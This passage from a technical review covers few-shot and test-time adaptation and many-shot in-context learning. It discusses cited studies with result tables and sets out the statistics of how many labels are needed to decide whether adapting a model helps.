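| Chest X-rays | 17.1 | 13.9 | 18.7 | 16.5 | 14.8 |

On three of the targets, accuracy keeps rising up to 16 shots. On chest X-rays, it stays close to the 14% expected from guessing among seven diagnoses. Six other methods also show no clear improvement there. Large-scale pre-training evidently didn't give CLIP the features this task needs, and sixteen labels per class were too few to make up for that. Brahma and Biswas don't report the unadapted model's accuracy, so the table shows the effect of additional labels but not the full gain from adaptation.

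The best number of parameters to learn again depended on the number of labels. Using a single prompt per class, Brahma and Biswas either learned the whole prompt or kept it centred on "a photo" and learned only how far to vary it. With one label per class, learning only the variation scored 30.7% on skin lesions, compared with 22.7% for learning the whole prompt. With eight labels per class, both scored about 51%.

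Extra labels can also hurt performance if they are spread unevenly across classes. Brahma and Biswas gave successive classes one, two, four or eight labels in a repeating cycle. On skin lesions, MIST scored 16.7% with this support set, about half its score with one label per class. On satellite images, it lost only 1 point. The result may depend on which classes received few labels.

### More examples in a prompt

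A language model can learn from examples in its prompt, which researchers call demonstrations. The model must process them again with every new query. In this literature, an "8-shot" prompt usually has eight demonstrations in total, however many classes there are.

Early models could fit only a few demonstrations in a prompt, but newer ones can take hundreds. In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025) compared short and long prompts on reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, two mathematics benchmarks (MATH500 and GSM8K) and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The first row of the next table gives GPT-4.1's average on eight BIG-Bench Hard tasks, and the other rows give results for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

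| Benchmark | 8 demonstrations | Long prompt | Demonstrations in the long prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIG-Bench Hard, eight tasks | 87.1 | 91.0 | 100 or 150 |
| MATH500 | 86.3 | 82.3 | 400 |
| GSM8K | 94.5 | 95.1 | 400, from MATH500 |
| GPQA | 57.1 | 56.7 | 250 |

The first row overstates the usual benefit, because Honda and colleagues chose those eight tasks after a trial run in which the long prompt had helped. Even on those tasks, accuracy rose by less than 1 point for each doubling of the demonstrations. The drop on MATH500 was about four of 100 test problems, so it could be due to chance. But GPT-4.1 also did no better with long prompts on these three benchmarks, partly because it more often answered in the wrong format.

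Honda and colleagues suggest that strong models already know the mathematics and science in these benchmarks, so a few demonstrations are enough to show what the question requires. The BIG-Bench Hard tasks depend more on conventions specific to each dataset, such as which kinds of translation error to report.

A short text could convey much of what the long prompts did. Honda and colleagues had GPT-4.1 turn the demonstrations into a "cheat sheet" of advice for difficult cases. With this sheet and two demonstrations, the model scored 90.0% on the eight tasks, compared with 91.0% for the full prompt, which was about 20 times as long. It scored 89.1% when given the eight demonstrations most similar to each question.

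#### Up to a thousand demonstrations

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, tested prompts with 4 to 128 demonstrations on nine language tasks. Average accuracy rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations.

To choose better demonstrations, they also trained a short set of prompt numbers on the whole training set with a small model, and recorded the direction in which each example pushed those numbers. They then chose examples whose average push was closest to that of the whole training set. With 128 demonstrations, Qwen2.5-72B averaged 58.1% across the nine tasks with this selection and 53.2% with random examples. Two of the tasks accounted for about 70% of that difference.

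They extended the test to 1,024 demonstrations on the four tasks with the most data:

| Task | Random, 128 | Random, 1,024 | Selected, 128 | Selected, 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 61.6 | 55.1 | 77.3 | 58.9 |
| HellaSwag (choose the likeliest ending) | 86.6 | 77.6 | 87.7 | 79.1 |
| Break (divide a question into steps) | 36.7 | 42.1 | 37.1 | 42.2 |
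| SMCalFlow (turn a request into code) | 38.2 | 52.7 | 40.2 | 52.8 |

Accuracy fell on the two tasks with a fixed set of answers and rose on the two with open-ended outputs. This is probably because a model needs far more examples to learn a formal language with its own commands and structure than to learn three labels. On the simpler tasks, more demonstrations eventually make the prompt longer without adding useful information.

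Selecting demonstrations helps less when the prompt is very long. On MNLI, selection added 15.7 points with 128 demonstrations but only 3.9 with 1,024. The 128 selected demonstrations beat 1,024 random ones by more than 22 points.

### Correct examples that lower accuracy

Even a few correct demonstrations can lower a model's score. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompt that only asks the model to reason step by step with one that includes three worked solutions, drawn at random from earlier successful attempts. Each cell of the next table gives the score without demonstrations, then with them.

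| Task | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Ministral 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | 83.2 → 79.8 | 67.7 → 77.9 | 87.5 → 68.1 |
| MiddleMatch (retrieval) | 31.3 → 46.1 | 79.3 → 80.5 | 62.0 → 49.5 |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 38.0 → 37.6 | 33.8 → 32.6 | 23.1 → 27.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 32.4 → 30.5 | 39.8 → 34.6 | 28.5 → 26.5 |
| AppWorld (completing tasks in apps) | 21.6 → 23.1 | 25.2 → 26.7 | 26.4 → 28.5 |

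The demonstrations lowered the score in eight of the fifteen cases, and the average change was −0.7 points. On MATH500, the most accurate model's score fell by 19 points, while the least accurate model's rose by 10. The weakest model also gained the most on MiddleMatch and HotpotQA. This resembles the pattern in labelled image adaptation, where models that were already accurate gained the least, but three models are too few to establish that the pattern holds for prompts.

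Image models improved steadily on average with more labels, so losses this large from correct examples look like a real difference. One possible reason is that a worked solution shows a method as well as an answer, and a model may copy a method that works less well for it than its own. The comparison doesn't test this explanation.

### Demonstrations that contradict the model's habits

Some demonstrations have to change a model's usual answer. On a task where the right answer is sometimes that a pronoun is ambiguous, the model given Honda and colleagues' cheat sheet still used common sense to choose a meaning. Removing the advice that encouraged this and adding an instruction against it raised accuracy from 87.0% to 89.7%.

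#### Legs on a peacock

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on edited images, such as a peacock with three legs. A model that answers "two" may be unable to count the legs, or it may be relying on what it learned about birds in training. Demonstrations with other animals help distinguish these explanations, because they prompt the model to use the image but can't teach it to count.

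They used five tasks covering number, colour, shape, direction and position. Where possible, they balanced the answers in each prompt and mixed ordinary images with edited or unusual ones. These are the changes in accuracy for Qwen3-VL when the number of demonstrations rose from zero to sixteen:

| Model size (parameters) | Images that contradict the habit | Ordinary images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 billion | +15.1 | −1.6 |
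| 235 billion | +27.2 | +2.9 |

If the demonstrations had only taught the answer format, performance should have improved on both kinds of image. The larger models kept improving up to 32 demonstrations. Models with 4 or 8 billion parameters gained less, and shuffling the labels in their demonstrations made little difference, so they probably made little use of the content.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also found that demonstrations made the models pay less attention to image regions associated with "peacock" and more to regions associated with "leg". Hiding the "peacock" regions from the 32-billion-parameter model raised its counting accuracy by 14.2 points without any demonstrations, so the model could already count better than it usually did.

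Demonstrations didn't help reliably when the ability itself was weak. On images of 8 to 16 simple shapes, where the model has no habitual answer, sixteen demonstrations improved accuracy for some counts and lowered it for others. Relying on a weak ability instead of habit can also lower accuracy. For the 32-billion-parameter model, demonstrations raised counting accuracy by 32.6 points on edited animals but lowered it by 7.0 points on ordinary ones, where the habitual answer is correct.

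#### A scratch that may or may not count

In *Criterion-Conditional In-Context Learning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn a new standard for a familiar judgement. For example, one factory may reject a part with any scratch, while another rejects only parts with serious damage. Each query comes with two prompts containing the same three images: one clearly normal, one clearly abnormal and one borderline. The prompts differ only in the label of the borderline image.

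The main measure, criterion sensitivity, is the share of borderline queries that a model answers correctly under both standards. Independent coin flips would score 25%. A model that ignores the standard gives the same answer both times and scores zero.

On industrial images, GPT-4o scored 29.7% with three demonstrations and 59.3% with nine. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved only from 13.8% to 18.1%. Most of the other open models scored below 20% with three demonstrations and improved little with six or nine. They did much better on clear-cut queries, so they could recognise defects but mostly applied their own standard.

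#### Why the two studies differ

In Wang, Wu and colleagues' tests, the correct answer is visible in the image, and the demonstrations only have to direct the model towards it. The correct answer for a borderline scratch depends on a standard that the model has to infer from the labels. With three demonstrations, only one label provides that information, whereas a balanced prompt of sixteen contains about eight images that contradict the model's usual answer. Yang and colleagues' measure is also stricter, since it requires two correct answers.

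Model size can't explain the whole difference, because both studies tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The model gained 15.5 points in the first study but had a criterion sensitivity of only 17.7% on industrial images in the second.

Training can teach a model to use such labels. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on queries paired with both versions of the prompt, so that the right answer depended on the borderline label. Its criterion sensitivity rose from 13.8% to 68.3% on new kinds of industrial object. It also rose from 8.5% to 57.1% on medical scans, although the fine-tuning included no scans. On surveillance video it reached only 14.8%. Like the transformers that passed the task-diversity threshold, this model had learned a way to use examples that worked beyond its training tasks.

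### Training on the demonstrations

A developer can also use the demonstrations to update the model's weights before each answer. Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, did this for ARC, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule. The solver must apply the rule to a new grid. Their method has three steps:

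1. It leaves out one example pair at a time and turns it into a practice question, with the other pairs as demonstrations.
2. It creates more practice questions by rotating and flipping the grids and swapping their colours.
3. It trains a small adapter on these questions, answers the real one and discards the adapter.

An 8-billion-parameter model reached 53.0% on the public validation puzzles, and training on each puzzle made accuracy up to six times as high as that of fine-tuned models that skipped this step. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on ten examples per task raised accuracy from 50.5% to 57.8%. The practice questions get more use out of the same labels, but the rotations and colour swaps also rely on the developer knowing which changes preserve a puzzle's rule.

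Reasoning models soon beat this result on ARC. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a separate set of puzzles by using more computation to reason at length.

The same examples tend to be useful for training and for prompting. Zhang, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on the 128 examples chosen by each selection method. Sets that worked better for fine-tuning also tended to work better as demonstrations in a prompt, especially on open-ended tasks.

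Other methods keep the weights fixed and have the model write instructions for itself after reviewing its attempts at training problems. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested three of these methods on the fifteen combinations of model and task in the table above. The best method significantly beat the better of the two simple prompts in only five of them. The gains tended to be smaller when the model's failures were more varied (a correlation of −0.5). A single set of instructions then has to correct many kinds of error, much as a single adapted model did not handle many corruptions well at once.

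### Demonstrations from several domains

None of these prompt studies varied the number of domains among the demonstrations while keeping their total number fixed, so there is little direct evidence on whether mixed demonstrations behave like the mixed support sets in Bohdal and colleagues' experiment. Honda and colleagues' GSM8K test is related, because its demonstrations and queries come from different mathematics benchmarks. Going from 8 demonstrations to 400 raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, but the model was already close to its limit.

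*Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) offers a closer comparison from robotics. Li, Zhao and colleagues studied a simulated robot arm whose control model receives recorded demonstrations as context. For each task, they chose the five demonstrations that looked most like the current scene. They then doubled the pool from 20 to 40 demonstrations by adding some from a second task.

When the two tasks looked different, the method always chose five demonstrations of the right task. When the tasks shared a scene and differed only in their goal, about half of the demonstrations it chose were of the wrong task. The success rate fell from 70.0% to 52.5% on one task and from 47.5% to 35.0% on the other. Each rate comes from 40 attempts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The experiment also mixed tasks rather than domains. These tasks call for different actions in the same scene, whereas images from different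 domains may still share the same labels.

Even within a single task, similarity was a poor guide to which demonstrations would help. Across 19 tasks, the success rate was 55.7% with the five most similar demonstrations and 55.5% with five random ones. Li and colleagues then ran 600 trials per task to identify the most helpful demonstrations, and the best five raised the success rate to 66.4%. On the seven tasks where they also tested the full pool of twenty, the best five beat it by 7.0 percentage points.

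## Can one tell beforehand whether to adapt?

A developer with a few labels can often spot a large loss before deploying an adapted model, but can rarely confirm a small gain. Detecting a 3-point gain takes about 860 labelled examples, far more than most few-shot support sets contain. Unlabelled data can't always settle the question either, because adapting can help in one deployment and hurt in another whose unlabelled data looks the same. Methods that decide case by case whether to adapt avoid much of the harm, but they often lose a good part of the gain too.

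### What a small labelled set can show

If a model answers 70% of queries correctly, its measured accuracy on 20 of them has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 10 percentage points, which is larger than most gains from adaptation.

A better test runs both models on the same queries. Score each query +1 if only the adapted model is right, −1 if only the unadapted model is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gain. Suppose the true gain is 3 points and exactly one of the models is right on 10% of queries. The adapted model is then the only correct one on 6.5% of queries, and the unadapted model on 3.5%. The variance of the score is:

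0.10 − 0.03² = 0.0991

With n queries, the standard error of the gain is √(0.0991/n). A test at the 5% level requires the measured gain to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To pass that test 80% of the time, the true gain must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, or 2.8 in total:

0.03 = 2.8 × √(0.0991/n), so n = 2.8² × 0.0991 / 0.03² ≈ 860

The same calculation gives these numbers for other cases:

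| True gain or loss | Queries on which only one model is right | Labels needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points | 5% | 430 |
| 3 points | 10% | 860 |
| 3 points | 20% | 1,730 |
| 10 points | 20% | 150 |
| 20 points | 30% | 50 |

In the 860-label case, testing the two models on separate sets of queries would take about 3,550 labels for each model. Using the same queries requires fewer labels because queries that both models get right, or both get wrong, add no noise to the comparison.

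The calculation assumes independent examples. Ten frames from one camera-trap burst, or ten recordings from one patient, are closer to one independent example than to ten.

Choosing whether to adapt takes fewer labels than proving that adaptation helps, because a wrong choice between two similar models loses little accuracy. Suppose a developer has 20 labels and adopts the adapted model only if it gets more of them right than the original. If adaptation truly raises accuracy by 3 points and the models disagree on 10% of examples, the adapted model comes out ahead 52% of the time, ties 28% of the time and falls behind 20% of the time. On average, the developer gains about 1.5 of the 3 points. If adaptation instead lowers accuracy by 3 points, the developer adopts the adapted model 20% of the time and loses 0.6 points on average.

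If the developer chooses the adapted model in a tie, these figures reverse, and the developer gains 2.4 points when adaptation helps and loses 1.5 when it hurts. The better tie-break therefore depends on how often similar adaptations have helped.

Real comparisons can be just as uncertain. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of adjusting a model's predictions on images with changed brightness or JPEG compression. Even with 75 labels, the chance of picking the worse one was 24% to 39%.

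### Labels for adapting or for checking

Labels used to train a model are a poor test of it, because the model will probably get those examples right. The developer therefore has to divide the labels between adapting and checking. On OfficeHome, accuracy rose by about 3.8 points with each doubling of the labels, so holding back half of them would lower accuracy by about that much. A few dozen held-back labels are usually too few to detect a difference of that size.

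Cross-validation avoids this division by using each label for both training and testing. In five-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the support set into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until every part has been the test set. The developer can then train the final model on all the labels.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk, 2023) tested such estimates on tasks with five new classes and five labelled images of each, comparing each estimate with accuracy on a much larger query set. Five-fold cross-validation was the best of four estimators, but its average error was between 8.7 and 14.0 points in all but one of 15 combinations of method and dataset. On miniImageNet, every estimator tested was wrong by more than 10 points at least half the time.

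A more sophisticated estimator probably couldn't do much better, because at 66% accuracy, an estimate from 25 independent test labels would be off by about 7.6 points on average through chance alone.

Holding out one image at a time for testing can give much worse accuracy estimates. Removing an image leaves its class with four training examples while the others have five, so the test image always belongs to the rarest class. For MAML, which fine-tunes a network on each task, the estimated accuracy on miniImageNet was 17%, while the true accuracy was 60%.

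A poor estimate can still rank models correctly if it is wrong by the same amount for all of them. Shimabucoro and colleagues therefore used cross-validation to choose among five few-shot methods for each task. On miniImageNet, this gave 63.7% to 64.3% accuracy, while using a prototypical network for every task gave 66.1%. Always making the right choice would have given 71.4%. Choosing by task also did worse than the best single method on Meta-Album, a collection from ten domains, but slightly better on CIFAR-FS. The best single method is only known in hindsight, but these results show that noisy choices can cancel out the benefit of having more options.

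Cross-validation was more useful for the smaller decision of how strong to make one penalty in a linear classifier. Choosing the strength this way raised accuracy by 1.7 points on CIFAR-FS and 2.8 on miniImageNet, but lowered it by 0.9 on Meta-Album. Xue and colleagues found with MixPro that even four target labels can be enough to choose reasonable settings.

*When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) analyses a method that fine-tunes several candidates, each suited to a different kind of shift, and keeps the one with the lowest error on a small labelled validation set. If at least one candidate fits the actual shift, choosing among them adds only a logarithmic term to the error bound. Including the unadapted model as a candidate gives some protection if none of the others fits.

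Other evidence can supplement the labels. *AutoAdapt* (2026) chooses how to adapt a model to hospital patients when only one to six of the available patients have the condition in question. It combines performance on held-out patients with measures of shift and of similarity between tasks, and gives less weight to evidence from few patients, even if each has many recordings. It beat the methods it was compared with on all six tasks.

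When data arrive in batches, the same label can be used first to choose a model and then for training. Zhang and colleagues fixed every model's predictions before requesting any labels, used the labels to choose a model for the current batch, then trained on them for later batches. On PACS, this raised accuracy from 59.7% to 72.6% with 393 labels per stream, of which about 71 also helped choose between models. Always using the newly trained model would have scored slightly higher, at 73.0%, so most of the gain came from training.

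### When the same data call for opposite choices

Without labels, a developer can only use signs such as the model's confidence or a change in its features to decide whether to adapt. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When Is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable from Unlabeled Evidence?*, ask whether such signs are enough to make the right choice. Their main theorem is that if two deployments produce the same signs but have different best actions, no selector that relies on these signs can be reliable.

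Their proof includes an example with three kinds of input. Here it is in terms of tissue images:

| Kind of image | Share of images | Unadapted model | Adapted model | Tumours at hospital A | Tumours at hospital B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45% | Tumour | Normal | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 25% | Normal | Tumour | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| 3 | 30% | Normal | Normal | 18.75% | 6.25% |

Adaptation lowers the error rate from 56% to 25% at hospital A but raises it from 21% to 53% at hospital B. Both hospitals have the same mix of images, so their unlabelled data are identical, and one cannot tell from those data whether to adapt.

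Suppose a selector adapts with probability p when it receives these data. It is right with probability p at hospital A and 1 − p at hospital B. If the two hospitals are equally likely, it is right half the time, whatever p is. A wrong choice adds at least 31 points of error, so the selector adds at least 15.6 points on average. More unlabelled images or a more powerful selector can't reduce this average. The no-free-lunch theorems for choosing among sources rest on a similar lack of information.

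A few labels can help a lot here. Five labelled images of kind 1 would usually be mostly tumours at hospital B and mostly normal at hospital A, so the majority label would identify the hospital about 90% of the time.

#### A shift in the average

Jhawar and Wang also analyse a simple adaptation. Two classes lie on a line, centred at −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the unadapted model separates them at zero. Adaptation moves the boundary to the average of n unlabelled examples. If all the data have shifted by the same amount, this helps only when the shift is larger than about √5/√n, which is 0.45 with 25 examples and 0.22 with 100. For smaller shifts, the noise in the estimated average does more harm than the shift.

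The average can also move without any change in how the classes look. Suppose it moves from 0 to 1, and the batch is large enough to measure this exactly:

| Cause | Error without adapting | Error after adapting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every example shifts by 1 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| The class at +2 grows from 50% to 75% of examples | 2.3% | 11.9% |

In the second case, the boundary should move slightly towards the rarer class, but adaptation moves it the other way. A selector can't distinguish the two cases from the average alone, but it could if it received all the examples, because the two classes would form clusters of different sizes.

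#### Tests with the same images in a different order

Jhawar and Wang tested five options: leaving the model alone, Tent, ROID, DeYO (another entropy-based method) and recalculating the normalisation averages. They presented the same images in random order and with similar images grouped together. The best option differed between the two orders in 157 of 270 pairs on CIFAR-100-C and in 33 of 36 on DomainNet-126, a set of photographs, paintings, sketches and clipart.

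They then trained selectors on other deployments where they knew which option was best. The next table gives the average accuracy lost, in points, compared with always choosing the best option.

| Rule | CIFAR-100-C | DomainNet-126 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never adapt | 4.98 | 1.93 |
| Selector that ignores image order | 1.25 | 1.93 |
| Selector that uses image order | 0.31 | 0.03 |

Information about the order of the images removed almost all of the loss, and on DomainNet-126, eleven numbers describing how the unadapted model's outputs changed over time were enough to do this. But this was an easy test for such a selector, because on DomainNet-126 leaving the model alone was best in every deployment where similar images arrived together, and ROID was best in most of the others. When Jhawar and Wang varied the deployments more randomly on CIFAR-100-C, the order-based selector lost 0.34 points,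 more than the 0.21 lost by an existing selector that ignores order.

These selectors are consistent with the theorem. They work because labeled data from earlier deployments showed which option tends to be best when particular signs appear. A developer without comparable records would not have this information.

### Withholding adaptation case by case

A system can also adapt to every new image and then decide whether to keep the result. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should This Case Be Adapted?*, developed such a system for segmentation. It works as follows:

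1. It takes one adaptation step on the image, without labels.
2. It compares the predictions before and after the step, and measures the share of pixels that changed or the number of separate regions that changed.
3. If this measure is above a cut-off, it returns the original prediction, which is called a rollback.
4. Otherwise it keeps a limited amount of adaptation, with a stricter limit for intermediate cases.

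The idea is that many scattered changes suggest an unstable update. The cut-offs come from a separate calibration set.

Wang and colleagues compared this router with eight steps of Tent on every image, using driving scenes and a model trained on scenes in ordinary conditions. Each image's score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, out of 100. An image counts as helped if its score rises by any amount relative to the unadapted model, and as hurt if it falls. The last two columns, in points per image, are calculated from the published shares and average changes.

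| Condition | Tent: helped, hurt | Router: helped, hurt, rolled back | Harm avoided | Gain given up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fog | 52%, 48% | 44%, 38%, 18% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Rain | 69%, 31% | 59%, 20%, 21% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Snow | 61%, 39% | 46%, 25%, 29% | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Night | 42%, 58% | 34%, 25%, 41% | 1.7 | 0.6 |

In fog, rain and snow, the router misses more improvement than the harm it prevents, so it gains only 0.7 to 1.0 points over the unadapted model, compared with 1.2 to 2.3 for Tent. At night, Tent lowers the average score by 1.2 points, and the router almost eliminates that loss. If all four conditions were equally common, Tent would gain about 1.0 point on average and the router about 0.6. Using Tent only during the day would gain 1.3. That rule benefits from hindsight, but the router also needs to know the condition, because its cut-offs differ by condition.

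The router makes more sense if a bad failure matters more than an equally large improvement. In fog, it reduced the average loss on images that adaptation hurt from 3.4 points to 0.9.

#### Choosing the right cases or just adapting less?

Wang and colleagues tested whether the router picks the right cases by comparing it with random rollbacks at the same rate. They measured the share of the changed area that became less accurate. On driving scenes, a simplified version of the router did no better than random overall, though it did better in fog. Most of the harm it avoided on these scenes therefore came from adapting less.

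On 230 heart scans, adaptation left the average score almost unchanged but made the score slightly worse for 59% of scans. The router, which chooses the cases to adapt, reduced that share to 20%, and none of 1,000 random assignments avoided as much harmful change. But Wang and colleagues could see these scans when they developed the router. When they fixed the design and applied it to a new set of prostate scans, adjusting only the cut-offs, it chose cases no better than random selection would.

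The cut-offs are uncertain. Those for the heart scans came from 20 calibration cases, and resampling them typically moved 15% of the test scans to a different group. Using the calibration set to choose a single number of adaptation steps for all scans was also unreliable. This method selected two steps for the heart scans and one for the main prostate dataset, when three would have been best for both.

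#### Using a few labels in each batch

Zhang and colleagues instead request a few labels from each batch. In the tests below, they switched from the current model to an alternative only if the alternative made fewer errors on the labelled images, and kept the current model when the two tied. These are the changes in accuracy relative to always keeping the current model, in points:

| Dataset | Always switch | Switch selectively |
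| --- | --- | --- |
| VLCS | −11.3 | −0.4 |
| PACS | −5.8 | +2.3 |
| ImageNet-C | +1.4 | +0.6 |

The selective rule avoids nearly all of the loss on VLCS and turns a loss into a gain on PACS. On ImageNet-C, where the alternative was better overall, it loses more than half of the gain. A version that uses a separate set of three labels to choose keeps about 73% of that gain.

Three labels per batch worked on PACS, even though they give little information about any one batch. Zhang and colleagues chose images on which the two models disagreed strongly, and the individual mistakes partly cancelled out over 816 batches. That took about 2,400 labels in total, so this isn't a few-shot result in the usual sense. Leaving the labelled images out of the score reduced the gain from 2.3 to 1.8 points, and choosing images at random reduced it further, to 0.9.

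Selection helps little when one option is nearly always best. On CIFAR-10-C, always recalculating the normalisation averages and combining each image with its mirror image scored 79.7%, while using about 600 labels to choose among the options scored 79.3%. But on PACS, when images arrived grouped by class, the same fixed rule scored only 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unadapted model and 51.3% with selection.

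### A procedure for deciding

The evidence supports a simple procedure:

1. Keep the unadapted model as a fallback, and decide in advance which model wins a tie. Favour the adapted model if similar adaptations have usually helped. Favour the unadapted one if there are warning signs, such as predictions that already lean heavily towards one class.
2. Before adapting, set aside some labelled queries from the places and periods in which the model will work. Choose them at random if possible. If the sample is biased enough to favour the wrong model, adding labels only makes the wrong choice more likely.
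3. Run both models on the same queries and count those that only one model gets right. Treat a small difference as unresolved. If there are too few labels to set any aside, use five-fold cross-validation to look for a large loss, and don't rely on its estimate of accuracy.
4. Repeat the check with new labels. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the correct labels changed but the models' predictions did not. A selector that gave old and new labels equal weight fell from 72.2% accuracy to 22.5%, while one that gradually discounted old labels recovered to 67.7%.
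5. Report hard tasks separately. Use one set of queries to identify them and another to measure the gain, because some tasks will look hard only through bad luck and would seem to improve on their own. Each task also needs enough queries. Detecting a 10-point loss takes about 150 if only one model is right on 20% of them, so a developer with 20 queries per task should combine the hard tasks before comparing the models.
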